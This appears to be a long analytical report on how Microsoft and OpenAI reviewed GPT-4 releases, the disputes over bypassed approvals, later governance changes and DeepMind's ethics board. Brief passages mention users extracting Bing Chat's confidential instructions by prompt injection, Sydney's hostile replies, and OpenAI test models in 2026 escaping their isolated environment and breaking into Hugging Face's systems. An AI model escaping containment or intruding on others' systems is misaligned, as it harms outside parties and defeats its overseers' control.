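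Microsoft's main argument was that the companies had set up the process on their own initiative in 2021, when no law required a safety review before release and two years before both made voluntary safety commitments at the White House. OpenAI added that the joint board already had features people were discussing for newer safety policies, such as a focus on the most capable models, a strong emphasis on adversarial testing and explicit attention to alignment, meaning whether a model does what its developers intend.

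The joint review also combined OpenAI's knowledge of how it had trained the model with Microsoft's knowledge of how large numbers of customers might use it. Microsoft had about 350 people working on responsible AI by mid-2023. It also had reason to be cautious because in 2016 it had to shut down Tay, a chatbot that began posting racist messages within hours of its release. If OpenAI had reviewed GPT-4 alone, it would have faced the same pressure to launch and had less experience of mass-market products.

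This is a good case for having the joint board rather than no second reviewer, and a company that imposes a review on itself does show some concern for safety. It is a weaker case for trusting the board's verdicts. The early start matters less if the first eligible model arrived much later, and because no law required the review, the companies could agree to change or abandon it. Both said in 2023 that it might evolve. Microsoft also needed access more than a vote, because its staff could have tested the model, reported what they found and left the decision to someone with no share in the revenue. In the same submission, Microsoft supported government licensing of highly capable models, which would have given an outside authority some power over both companies.

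## Four disputes over the release of GPT-4 models, 2022 to 2023

When Microsoft and OpenAI described their joint board to the UK government in October 2023, both gave GPT-4 as an example of a model it had reviewed. Neither mentioned that Microsoft had tested a version of GPT-4 on members of the public in India without the joint board's approval. That test is the subject of one of four disputes over GPT-4 models that have since become public, largely through former OpenAI staff and directors. Two of the disputes arose because Microsoft went ahead with the India test and the launch of Bing Chat. In the other two, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, reportedly told colleagues that the joint board had approved features it hadn't approved, and that a new model didn't need its approval.

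### The test in India

Microsoft was testing chatbots in India long before GPT-4 existed, so the dates are easy to confuse. After Bing Chat launched in early 2023, a Microsoft spokesperson said the Indian tests began in late 2020 and mentioned only "earlier models", according to Semafor's *Early testers reported problems with Microsoft's rogue chatbot Sydney*. OpenAI tested GPT-4 for more than six months before releasing it in March 2023, so Microsoft could have had a version by about September 2022.

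In *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’*, Mollman (2023) described a complaint that a user in India made about Microsoft's chatbot, Sydney, on 23 November 2022. The GPT-4 test most likely took place in the second half of 2022, though it is hard to date more exactly. The complaint fits that period, but Sydney may still have been running on an older model that day.

The joint board should have reviewed the model first, since its procedure covered a model's first release and applied to Microsoft's launches as well as OpenAI's. The people in the trial were ordinary Bing users who reportedly didn't know they were using GPT-4, though Microsoft might not have considered a small trial in one country a release.

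OpenAI's directors learned of the test informally. Madhyamam Online's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing* summarised the findings about India from The New Yorker's April 2026 investigation of Altman. Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur who was then a director, heard about the test after a board meeting at which Altman hadn't mentioned it. This was probably the December 2022 meeting at which he discussed the joint board's approvals for GPT-4. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, described the incident as "kind of completely ignored". Windows Central's *Sam Altman's ouster as OpenAI CEO was reportedly a cocktail of deception* gave a similar account of Altman's silence, and noted that OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations.

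It is unclear how much OpenAI's managers knew beforehand. Madhyamam Online reported both that OpenAI had advised against the India test and that Microsoft hadn't disclosed it to OpenAI's leadership. Both could be true if Microsoft consulted OpenAI's safety staff, was advised against the test, and ran it without telling the leadership. The site may also have confused the test with the launch of Bing Chat, which OpenAI did reportedly warn against. If OpenAI did advise against the India test, Microsoft overrode its partner's objection, which is much worse than forgetting to ask.

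The missing approval became public about a year and a half later, when Daniel Kokotajlo, who had resigned from OpenAI in April 2024, told the New York Times about it. Frank Shaw, a Microsoft spokesman, told the newspaper that the tests in India had not involved GPT-4. Microsoft later withdrew the denial and confirmed Kokotajlo's account.

Madhyamam Online placed that confirmation after the New Yorker's investigation, which would date it to 2026. This must be a mistake, because the blogger thezvi reported it in *OpenAI #8* in June 2024.

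Kevin Roose, who covered the story for the New York Times, called this kind of public reversal "very rare". He thought that some people at Microsoft either hadn't known about the test or hadn't wanted to admit to it. If Shaw didn't know, a large company could not establish, well over a year later, which model it had shown to the public. Good records from the review process would have let him find out quickly.

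The story might have stayed private for longer if Kokotajlo had signed OpenAI's exit papers, which included a promise not to criticise the company. He refused, understanding that he would lose his vested shares, although OpenAI later restored them. In June 2024 he, Hilton and eleven other current and former employees of AI companies signed an open letter asking for protection for staff who raise concerns about risk. They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws concentrate on illegal conduct. No law required the joint board's approval, so an employee who wanted to report that the board had been bypassed might have had little legal protection.

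In 2026, Rosie Campbell testified about the India test as a witness for Elon Musk in his lawsuit against OpenAI, Altman and Microsoft. She had worked on safety at OpenAI from 2021 to 2024. According to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*, she said the model did not present a huge risk, but she objected because OpenAI needed "to set strong precedents as the technology gets more powerful".

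She rightly concedes that the early GPT-4 was weak at hacking and bad at acting on its own, and that a small trial of a search chatbot was unlikely to do serious harm. Even if requiring two companies to approve every small trial would be too slow, Microsoft could have asked the joint board to exempt small trials, and the two companies could have debated it. Instead, Microsoft went ahead without approval and decided for itself how small a risk had to be to skip the review, a decision the joint board existed to make.

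### Toner asks for the documents

In December 2022, three months before GPT-4's release, Altman told OpenAI's directors that the joint board had approved several of the model's features. Helen Toner, a director who worked on AI policy, asked to see the paperwork. The New Yorker reported that she found the joint board had not approved two of the most contentious features. One let customers fine-tune the model, which means training it further on their own examples, and the other let it work as a personal assistant.

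Both features can make a model riskier than the version that testers first examined. A customer who fine-tunes a model can weaken its training to refuse harmful requests, sometimes without meaning to. A personal assistant may act on a user's behalf, so a mistake can mean sending the wrong email rather than just giving a bad answer in a chat window. The directors would therefore have learned little about either feature from the approval of GPT-4 as a chatbot.

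Altman may simply have been mistaken. Several features were under discussion at once, and a busy chief executive could easily lose track of which had cleared review. His statement alone put no user in danger, since there was time to correct it before GPT-4 came out. But the directors' job was to oversee him, and they were relying on his word here. If Toner hadn't asked for the documents, they would have gone on believing that the joint board had approved features it had not.

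The paperwork was useful here because Toner could check Altman's claim against it. This is a reason to have a formal review, even when both companies profit from a release.

Toner and McCauley testified by video in Musk's lawsuit that the directors often lacked information. Toner said the directors learned of ChatGPT's launch in November 2022 from social media, according to Daily Journal's *OpenAI board learned of ChatGPT launch on social media, former director testifies*. ChatGPT was probably below the joint board's threshold, so its launch did not bypass that board, but it suggests how little the directors might have heard about a launch that did. McCauley, who joined the board of directors in 2018, was at first "cautiously optimistic" that its non-profit structure could resist pressure from investors. She said the directors later had "real doubts" about what Altman told them, according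 to the local news site Piedmont Exedra.

Toner was not especially impressed by the safety testing either. Lopatto (2026), who covered the trial for the Verge, reported that Toner compared making AI models to alchemy instead of chemistry and thought there was no clear-cut way to test them for safety. Toner said the joint safety board's methods became "somewhat less slapdash" over time. She was using the board's paperwork to check on the chief executive, but an approval from a slapdash review is less reliable than it looks. The directors would have needed to know how the board reached its decisions as well as what they were.

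### The launch of Bing Chat

Microsoft launched Bing Chat in February 2023, using a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI was still developing. Within days, users were posting hostile and bizarre replies from the chatbot. In a long conversation, it told the New York Times columnist Kevin Roose that its real name was Sydney, and the newspaper put the exchange on its front page. Users also tricked the chatbot into revealing confidential instructions through prompt injection, which involves inserting or hiding commands in the text a model reads.

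Later that year, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had warned Microsoft "about the perils of rushing to integrate" its technology without more training (quoted in HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready*) and had suggested moving more slowly. OpenAI reportedly wanted more time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers. The warnings described fairly well what then went wrong. However, the Journal relied on unnamed sources, as Neowin's *Microsoft was reportedly warned about putting GPT-4 in Bing Chat too early* noted, so the evidence is weaker than it is for the India test, which Microsoft confirmed.

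It's unclear whether Bing Chat bypassed the joint board. The Journal reported that Microsoft didn't follow OpenAI's advice, not that it skipped a board vote. But OpenAI's warnings are puzzling if the board worked as its description suggests. If both companies had to approve each launch, OpenAI's members could have voted no instead of pleading with Microsoft to slow down.

There are a few possible explanations. The joint board may have approved the model before OpenAI's staff became worried about the product. OpenAI's members may not have had a veto, since neither company has said how many votes a release needed. Or they may have had one and been unwilling to use it. Microsoft had announced its $10 billion investment in OpenAI in January 2023, a month before the launch, and it would have been awkward to block the first big product Microsoft had built with the new model. A developer may find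 it hard to veto a release by a partner that supplies its money and computers, even when the rules plainly allow it.

OpenAI also had a conflict of interest. It was already offering ChatGPT to the public, and Bing Chat would compete with it for users. Some people at Microsoft, in turn, worried that ChatGPT would draw attention away from the new Bing. A Microsoft manager who heard OpenAI asking for a delay could reasonably have wondered whether it was protecting its own product. OpenAI's advice turned out to be right, so this suspicion would have led Microsoft to the wrong decision. Reviewers with no competing product could have given the same advice more credibly.

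Microsoft had also received an earlier warning from its own users. Mollman's account of the Indian complaint shows that at least one tester had found Sydney disturbing more than two months before the launch. Microsoft defended its testing in India by saying that what it learned there had helped with the new Bing. Early release is meant to work that way, but a trial makes a product safer only if someone with the authority to delay the launch reads the complaints. Either the complaint about Sydney didn't reach such a person, or that person thought the fault could wait.

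Microsoft acted quickly once the complaints became public, capping the length of conversations and later relaxing the caps. The launch embarrassed the company and upset some users, but the damage was modest, and Microsoft could fairly say it had learned things no laboratory test would have taught it. Relying on users to find faults after release would be much harder to defend for a model that could help someone break into a power station, because the first serious fault they found might already have caused the harm.

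### Murati and GPT-4 Turbo

The fourth dispute began inside OpenAI. Mira Murati, its chief technology officer at the time, later testified that Altman had falsely told her that the company's lawyers had excused a new model from the safety board's review. She checked with Jason Kwon, OpenAI's general counsel, whose account didn't match Altman's, and then sent the model through the review. Peters (2026) reported her testimony for the Verge in *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn’t trust Sam Altman’s words*.

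The model was reportedly GPT-4 Turbo, a cheaper and faster version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. There was a reasonable case for exempting it from review, since the joint board had already reviewed GPT-4 and a new version that does much the same things at a lower price may not need the whole process again. But a lower price also makes misuse cheaper, and developers sometimes change a model's abilities when they only mean to make it faster. Lawyers could help decide whether the rules covered such a case, but according to Murati, OpenAI's lawyers hadn't given the answer Altman attributed to them.

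OpenAI told the New Yorker that the matter was "not a big deal". That is a fair description of the outcome, since Murati checked, the model went through review, and nobody has shown that the dispute led to any harm. It is less convincing as a defence of the process, because the model might have skipped review if Murati had taken her chief executive at his word, as most employees would. Her testimony does not establish whether Altman knew he was wrong. He could have misremembered a conversation with Kwon or mistaken a tentative opinion for a final one.

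Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* reported Murati's broader concern that Altman would tell one colleague one thing and the next "completely the opposite". This is consistent with her account of GPT-4 Turbo and with the New Yorker's account of the December 2022 meeting, where Altman's version also differed from the paperwork, but it doesn't prove either account. Murati now runs another AI company, Thinking Machines Lab, though she was testifying under threat of perjury, as Futurism's *Under Oath* pointed out.

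Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, went further than Murati by contending, in his questions to another witness, that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review. This contradicts her evidence that she sent it through, unless OpenAI released it before the review was complete. The witness, David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, was giving opinions on how non-profit organisations should behave, and he had to assume that Molo's version was true. On that assumption, he said, the directors could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. His opinion on directors' duties may well be sound, but it adds nothing to the evidence about what happened to GPT-4 Turbo. Piedmont Exedra reported that Musk's side was paying Schizer $1,500 an hour and that he estimated his fees so far at $300,000 to $375,000.

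### Who went ahead and who noticed

People who distrust commercial partners can point to India and Bing Chat. Business Insider reported that Campbell herself thought Microsoft was less likely than OpenAI to be devoted to safety. Microsoft had its own copy of the technology and a search engine to put it in, so the joint board could object to a trial but apparently couldn't stop one.

OpenAI could have better addressed the problem with the India test by withholding the model until the joint board had approved it. Removing Microsoft from the board would not have fixed the problem, because Microsoft would still have had the model and would have lost one of its few formal obligations to consult OpenAI before using it.

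In the two disputes about Altman, the pressure to skip or misreport the review came from the developer's own chief executive and would have existed without any partner. In theory, a partner is most useful in such cases. Microsoft's members of the joint board didn't work for Altman and could have asked why GPT-4 Turbo wasn't on their list. In the reported accounts, though, Murati and Toner found the discrepancies, and both belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft's members may have known nothing about the matter. They also had little reason to look, since Microsoft, too, stood to earn money from a cheaper GPT-4.

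In these disputes, the reviewers' willingness to check seems to have mattered more than their having separate employers. Toner asked for documents, and Murati asked a lawyer. Someone told McCauley after the meeting about India, which the formal briefing had left out. None of them was acting as a member of the joint board, as far as their accounts show, and each could easily have let the matter go.

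Four cases are too few to measure how often either company bypassed its review, and these four reached journalists and lawyers who were looking for failures. The joint board may have handled many other launches properly, but people rarely resign or sue over those. Other bypasses may have gone unnoticed. The cases do show that the rule requiring review did not guarantee one, even when the companies knew about the rule.

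### The verdict on Musk's claims

Much of the sworn evidence exists only because Musk sued. He accused OpenAI, its president Greg Brockman, Altman, and Microsoft of betraying OpenAI's non-profit mission, and the case went to trial in Oakland, California, in April 2026. Musk was not a neutral accuser, since he owned a competing AI developer, xAI. Altman testified that Musk had wanted to control OpenAI and profit from it himself. Under questioning, Campbell agreed that in her "speculative opinion" OpenAI's approach to safety was better than xAI's.

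The lawyers used the disputes over safety review mainly to argue about whether Altman was honest. Axios' *Altman and Musk put AI trust on trial* (2026) describes how Musk's lawyers cross-examined Altman about earlier testimony from Murati, Toner and others to attack his credibility. Lopatto noted that Microsoft's lawyers kept asking witnesses to confirm that Microsoft had not been present at the events they were describing. That was a sensible defence to a claim about OpenAI's non-profit mission, but it would have been a poor answer to Campbell's evidence about India, where Microsoft had run the test.

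The judge tried to keep the safety of AI out of the case. She refused to let Molo have Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, discuss the risk of human extinction. According to Local News Matters' *Musk v. Altman*, she told the lawyers that this was "not a trial on the safety of AI" but one about breach of charitable trust. She also remarked that Musk was developing the same technology. Even a verdict in his favour might therefore not have shown whether the jury believed the evidence about the joint board.

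The jury rejected Musk's claims because he brought them too late. No court has ruled on whether Altman misled Murati or the directors, or on whether Microsoft broke its agreement with OpenAI by testing GPT-4 in India.

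## Microsoft's place in OpenAI's governance from 2023 to 2026

On 17 November 2023, long before the trial, OpenAI's directors voted four to none to dismiss Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid". According to Piedmont Exedra, they relied partly on a report by Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist and one of the four, which accused Altman of "a consistent pattern of lying". Five days later the directors voted to bring him back. Microsoft had no vote on either decision because it had no seat on the board, but it played a large part in Altman's return.

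### The job offer of November 2023

Nadella testified in 2026 that Altman's dismissal had surprised him. He thought a director should have called him first because Microsoft was OpenAI's largest investor, and he called the episode "amateur city", according to Courthouse News' *Microsoft CEO calls OpenAI ‘amateur city’ in Musk-Altman feud*. When Greg Brockman decided to leave with Altman, Nadella worried that many employees would follow. He tried to hire both men, partly to keep them from starting a new company or joining Google or Musk's xAI. Microsoft then offered a job to everyone at OpenAI, and hundreds said they would go.

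Microsoft's offer to hire OpenAI's employees made Altman's dismissal much harder for the directors to sustain. Employees who objected to it no longer had to find new jobs separately. They could move together and continue much the same work, because Microsoft already had the computers, the money and a licence to OpenAI's technology. Sutskever changed his vote because he feared the upheaval would destroy OpenAI. Three of the four directors who had voted for the dismissal then resigned, including Toner and McCauley, who had each discovered gaps in what Altman told them about safety reviews.

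Republic World's *'Amateur City'* reported that Nadella denied Microsoft had pressed the directors to restore Altman, though he agreed that it wanted stability. His account is plausible, since any company whose products depended on OpenAI would have wanted to keep its staff together, and the employees made their own choice. But Microsoft's offer weakened the directors whether or not the company intended to interfere. If the chief executive misled them about a safety review, their last resort was to dismiss him. They could hardly do that against the wishes of the staff while a wealthy partner was ready to hire everyone who left, and later directors presumably know this too.

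Musk's lawyer asked Nadella about a podcast interview in which he had described Microsoft as "below them, above them and around them". Nadella replied that he had been talking about technology and that Microsoft would have kept its position in AI even if OpenAI had collapsed. His reply answers the charge that Microsoft controlled OpenAI, but it also shows why Microsoft was in a strong position that week, since it had less to lose from a long stand-off than the directors did.

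Microsoft also had some influence over who replaced them. The jury saw texts in which Nadella and Altman discussed new directors, and Nadella acknowledged opposing one candidate, Diane Greene, because she had been an executive at Google. This was a sensible commercial objection, since directors see confidential plans and Google was Microsoft's main competitor in AI, but it had nothing to do with whether Greene would oversee safety well. The testimony doesn't establish that Nadella's objection decided the matter, but a reasonable outsider could doubt the independence of directors whose selection the chief executive had discussed with the largest investor.

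### The observer seat

Soon after Altman's return, Microsoft got a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's board. An observer can usually listen, read board papers and speak, so Microsoft was less likely to be surprised again.

An observer from the partner could help a safety review. If a Microsoft observer had attended the December 2022 meeting where Altman discussed GPT-4, the directors might have learned that Microsoft had run the India test. But the observer might not have known about the test, or might have kept quiet. Directors may also speak less freely about a partner when its representative is in the room. OpenAI's directors could hardly have discussed frankly whether Microsoft was bypassing the joint board.

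Microsoft gave up its observer seat on OpenAI's board in July 2024, less than eight months after getting it. Warren reported in *Microsoft and Apple ditch OpenAI board seats amid regulatory scrutiny* that OpenAI would hold meetings with its closest partners instead. The scrutiny came from competition regulators, who ask whether one company controls another or weakens its rivals. These concerns overlap with those about safety review, but a partner can satisfy the regulators and still have a strong financial interest in an early release.

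Giving up the observer seat didn't change Microsoft's contracts. Its three investment deals had given it the right to place 20 full-time employees inside OpenAI and to take part in "major decisions" that affected how it sold the technology, Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. Microsoft was eventually to be entitled to one such employee for every ten at OpenAI. These employees might learn more about a model from daily work than an observer would from occasional meetings. Delaying a major model might count as a major decision because it would affect Microsoft's sales, but the testimony didn't define the term.

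### The Safety and Security Committee

In 2024 OpenAI formed a Safety and Security Committee of four directors, none of whom represented Microsoft. Its chair is Zico Kolter, who heads the machine-learning department at Carnegie Mellon University, and another member is Paul Nakasone, a retired general who used to lead US Cyber Command. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was at first a member but stepped down that year. O'Brien (2025), in *The professor leading OpenAI’s safety panel*, reported that observers saw his departure as giving the committee more independence. A chief executive who is responsible for sales as well as safety has much the same conflict of interest as a commercial partner, so it made little sense to exclude Microsoft but keep Altman.

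Kolter told O'Brien that the committee could delay a model until the company added certain safeguards. Its work covers cyberattacks, biological weapons, the theft of model weights and the effects of chatbots on mental health.

The committee became more important in October 2025, when OpenAI turned its commercial arm into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. A non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints the company's directors. The attorneys general of California and Delaware allowed the change in return for 20 commitments. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign by critics of the change, has checked these one by one. Those that bear most directly on release decisions are:

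- On safety and security, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, which is to ensure that AGI (artificial general intelligence) benefits all of humanity. They may not consider shareholders' financial interests.
- The committee belongs to the foundation and can require safeguards, including a halt to a release.
- Its chair may not be a director of the company but can observe all the meetings of the company's directors.
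- Within a year, at least one other person had to serve as a director of the foundation alone.
- The company must give the foundation the staff and resources it reasonably needs.

Kolter told O'Brien that these terms largely confirmed powers the committee already had. But OpenAI has now committed to the terms with two public officials, so it can't drop them as easily as it could drop an agreement with Microsoft.

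Some evidence suggests that the committee uses its powers. In November 2025 Kolter wouldn't say whether it had ever held up a release. At the trial six months later, he testified that it had formally requested a delay twice, and that its requests for more information had delayed other models. He said it had met no resistance. This is a better record than anyone has shown for the joint board, whose refusals, if any, remain unknown. However, Not For Private Gain points out that Kolter's testimony leaves open when and why the committee acted. A company might also accept a short delay more readily than a long one.

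Because Microsoft is not on the committee, it can't use a vote to stall OpenAI models that compete with its own, and the two companies can't trade leniency on each other's products. Committee members also don't have to explain a delay to a Microsoft manager who is waiting for the model.

The committee is still not independent of OpenAI. By September 2026 Kolter was still the only director of the foundation who wasn't also a director of the company, so the committee's other members sat on both boards. As company directors they normally have to consider shareholders' interests, but on safety matters they must disregard them, and outsiders can't check whether they do. The foundation also has a financial interest. It holds OpenAI shares worth close to $200 billion and funds its charitable work from them, so a delay that reduces the share price leaves it with less to give away.

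David Vélez and Robin Vince, who joined OpenAI's board in July 2026, run companies that are large enough customers for OpenAI to profile them on its website. Excluding one commercial partner from a safety review may therefore leave other commercial interests on the board, though neither director is known to sit on the safety committee.

The committee's members work part-time, and Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that they had staff of their own. If they have none, they depend on managers to report problems, as the directors relied on them when Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India. This matters most when something goes wrong before release. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models it was testing had escaped their isolated environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI's staff had linked suspicious activity to the tests in late June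 but advised that there was no need to stop the tests. Unlike the joint board's remit, the committee's includes the development of models, but it isn't publicly known whether anyone told the committee about the earlier signs. OpenAI said the committee would oversee the investigation.

Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI policy group Encode, told O'Brien in 2025 that he was "cautiously optimistic", particularly if the committee could hire people. Less than a year later, he and four others signed Not For Private Gain's much more critical assessment.

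### Who could declare the arrival of AGI

Microsoft and OpenAI handled the decision about whether a system counts as AGI quite differently from decisions about safety. OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans "at most economically valuable work". When Microsoft first invested in 2019, OpenAI agreed to license only some of its "pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft could therefore profit from ordinary models, while the non-profit would keep control of the most powerful ones.

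TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance* reported that only OpenAI's directors could declare that AGI had arrived. After such a declaration, Microsoft could have kept using the models it already had, but it risked losing access to later ones. The contract also barred Microsoft from using OpenAI's research to develop AGI itself.

Deciding whether OpenAI had achieved AGI involved a clear conflict of interest. Declaring AGI would have freed OpenAI from obligations to Microsoft, its largest investor, so OpenAI's directors might have been tempted to do so early. If Microsoft had been the judge, it would have had a strong incentive to find that AGI had not arrived. Both could have argued in good faith, because the definition in OpenAI's charter leaves room to disagree about which work is valuable and how much of it counts as "most".

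The companies first tried to replace the judgment with a number. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) quotes a December 2024 news report about their 2023 agreement. Under it, OpenAI would achieve AGI only when its systems could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion in total. A very capable system that made little money wouldn't count. Profit is easier to measure than intelligence, though someone must still forecast what a system "could generate". The definition also protects the investors, since Microsoft would lose its rights only once OpenAI's systems could earn enough to pay it in full.

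The history of that test shows that two companies may agree on a definition because it suits them both, even if it no longer measures what it was supposed to. The same risk applies to the thresholds for safety review, which Microsoft and OpenAI also set together and kept secret.

In October 2025, OpenAI announced that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI it made (OpenAI, 2025). This requirement protects Microsoft against a premature declaration, but the panel apparently couldn't act if OpenAI chose not to make one. The announcement didn't explain who would choose or pay the experts, although a panel appointed by one of the companies would have its own conflict of interest.

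The same agreement made less depend on the panel. Microsoft's rights to models and products would now last through 2032 even if OpenAI reached AGI first. A panel verdict that OpenAI had reached AGI would still have ended OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft. It would also have ended Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods, unless those rights had already expired in 2030.

The companies dropped the arrangement six months later. Under terms that OpenAI (2026) announced in April, its payments to Microsoft run through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison takes this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applies, and so does Foley (2026) in *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*.

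Microsoft and OpenAI were each unwilling to let the other's interest decide whether OpenAI had reached AGI, so they first appointed an independent panel and then removed the money that depended on the answer. Nobody has reported a similar step for their joint safety reviews, where an independent panel would have been at least as useful. The likely reason is that a declaration of AGI would have helped one company at the other's expense, which gave each a motive to insist on a neutral verdict, while both usually gain from a release. The people who might suffer from an unsafe release took no part in the negotiations, so no negotiator had the same motive to ask for a panel.

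### Microsoft's interests after the 2026 agreement

The two rewritten agreements loosened the partnership without ending it. The table compares them with the terms that Microsoft (2025) described in January 2025.

| | January 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models | Through 2030 | Through 2032, exclusive until AGI | Through 2032, no longer exclusive |
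| Where OpenAI can sell access to its models for use in other software | Only on Azure, Microsoft's cloud | Only on Azure until AGI | Any cloud, but Azure comes first |
| OpenAI's revenue payments to Microsoft | Through 2030 | Until the panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a total cap |

In October 2025, Microsoft owned roughly 27% of OpenAI, a stake worth about $135 billion. The stake would have been 32.5% without OpenAI's recent funding rounds, and later rounds have probably reduced it further. Neither company gave a new figure in April 2026, when they called Microsoft "a major shareholder". Nadella agreed at the trial that Microsoft owned more of the company than the non-profit did. The 2025 changes also removed the cap on Microsoft's profits from its investment, so a very successful model is now worth more to Microsoft.

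In the quarter that ended on 30 September 2026, OpenAI brought Microsoft $10 billion in revenue, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than Xbox brought in, according to *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026). That is more than the whole partnership had brought in by March 2025, although the two totals may not count exactly the same things. A delay to a major OpenAI model could now affect Microsoft's quarterly results.

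Microsoft also depends on OpenAI's ability to pay for computing. OpenAI agreed in 2025 to buy another $250 billion of Azure services. Foley reports that OpenAI accounted for 45% of Microsoft's $625 billion backlog of cloud orders, or about $281 billion. OpenAI can pay that much only if its models sell very well or investors keep supplying money, so even a partner that only rents out computers has a strong interest in successful launches. OpenAI depends on Microsoft too. Tech Newsday's *OpenAI flags reliance on Microsoft and compute as key risks* (2026) reported that OpenAI warned investors in March 2026 that Microsoft provided "a substantial portion of our financing and compute".

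The new revenue terms have mixed effects on Microsoft's incentive to release models quickly. Microsoft used to give OpenAI 20% of what it earned from selling OpenAI's models through Azure, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*, and it now keeps everything. The cap on OpenAI's payments to Microsoft may weaken the incentive. If OpenAI is going to reach the cap before the end of 2030, a month's delay only postpones money that Microsoft will receive anyway; otherwise, Microsoft loses that month's share for good. The announcement gave no figure for the cap, so outsiders can't tell which case applies.

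Microsoft has also gained a stronger reason to want OpenAI's launches delayed. The October 2025 agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, and it has since released more models of its own (Sweezy, June 2026, *Microsoft Reduces OpenAI Dependency With In-House Frontier Models*). One of them, MAI-Thinking-1, entered public preview in August after an initial release to a small group of customers. It is a general-purpose reasoning model, so it may compete with OpenAI's models for some customers. With $10 billion a quarter at stake, Microsoft probably still gains more from OpenAI's success than from its delays, but this could differ for a particular product.

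Microsoft's contracts with OpenAI can affect releases that nobody at Microsoft reviews. OpenAI's products must appear first on Azure unless Microsoft "cannot and chooses not to" support what they need. Read literally, that wording might oblige OpenAI to delay a product that Azure can't yet support but Microsoft still wants. The October 2025 agreement also permitted OpenAI to release open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, if they met certain capability criteria. OpenAI apparently needed Microsoft's agreement to release models this way, even though a developer can't recall an open-weight model once people have copied it.

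OpenAI now has other large partners. It agreed in 2025 to run services on Google's cloud, and in February 2026 it made Amazon the only outside cloud company to distribute Frontier, OpenAI's platform for managing AI agents. The plan to sell through Amazon reportedly prompted the April renegotiation, because Microsoft thought it might break its contract with OpenAI. Amazon later completed a $50 billion investment and holds about 5% of OpenAI, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cited the Financial Times.

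OpenAI may soon have many more shareholders. Fortune (2026) reported in June that OpenAI, which investors then valued at $852 billion, had filed confidentially to sell shares to the public. Not For Private Gain has asked the company to confirm that the safety committee's contractual rights would survive the sale.

### Whether the joint board still exists

Neither Microsoft nor OpenAI appears to have announced the end of the joint board, but their recent public accounts don't show that it still meets.

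Microsoft's later accounts of release decisions describe reviews by its own staff. In October 2024 it launched Copilot Voice, a voice assistant that uses OpenAI's GPT-4o. Microsoft's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) says that a Microsoft team arranged red-teaming of both GPT-4o and the finished product. Among other things, the testers looked for ways to make it imitate a person's voice, and Microsoft added a mechanism to block voices that strayed too far from the approved ones. The report's account doesn't mention approval by the joint board, though GPT-4o's voice features may have fallen below the board's threshold.

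According to Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026), the company's staff handled nearly 2,500 reviews of generative AI products and features and more than 450 reviews of sensitive uses from July 2025 to June 2026. Brad Smith and Kevin Scott still led its Responsible AI Council. Under OpenAI's published procedure, OpenAI's own advisers, executives and directors likewise make the release decisions on its models. The announcements of October 2025 and April 2026 dealt with licences, cloud services and money, and neither mentioned a joint review.

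This silence is weak evidence that the joint board has lapsed or become less important. Altman also left the board out when he described OpenAI's safety testing to the US Senate in May 2023, although it certainly existed then.

OpenAI would have good reasons to end the joint veto. It would now let Microsoft delay a competitor's products, and Amazon could reasonably ask for the same right. In the earlier illustration, each company refused 10% of safe models. If OpenAI, Microsoft, Amazon and Google all had to approve a release and their errors were independent, they would hold up 34% of safe models, compared with 19% for two companies. OpenAI's own committee can now delay a model without giving the other three companies a vote.

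That committee can't take over the joint board's other job, reviewing Microsoft's launches. If the joint board no longer operates, Microsoft alone may decide whether to release its products that use OpenAI's models, as it did in practice when it tested GPT-4 in India. The October 2025 agreement extended Microsoft's rights to models that OpenAI develops after AGI, "with appropriate safety guardrails", but the announcement didn't explain what those guardrails were or who would decide whether they were good enough.

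## DeepMind and Anthropic: large investors with a different place in safety review

Google bought DeepMind, a London AI laboratory, for $600 million in January 2014, according to *DeepMind and Google*. As the owner, Google can replace DeepMind's managers and change the rules they work under, so it has never needed a seat on the laboratory's safety reviews. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has raised about $51 billion from Amazon and Google, but the shares it gave them carry no votes.

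### The ethics board promised to DeepMind

As part of the purchase, Google agreed to set up an ethics and safety board to prevent abuse of its AI technology. The public first heard of the board through a leak to The Information, a technology news site. Senior people at DeepMind later confirmed that it existed, but The Guardian reported in 2017 that the laboratory refused to say who sat on it, what it discussed or whether it had ever met. The newspaper had questioned both companies several times since the sale and received one on-the-record answer.

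The board may have done careful work in private, but outsiders couldn't tell whether it had ever met, so it didn't provide independence in appearance. Microsoft and OpenAI disclosed very little about their joint board, but they did describe its procedure.

DeepMind's managers wanted something stronger and spent years negotiating with Google for an independent legal structure, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Unit DeepMind Tried and Failed to Win AI Autonomy From Parent*. One idea was to give DeepMind the same legal structure as a non-profit. As techyes relayed it, the founders reasoned that no single company should control AI as powerful as what they were trying to build.

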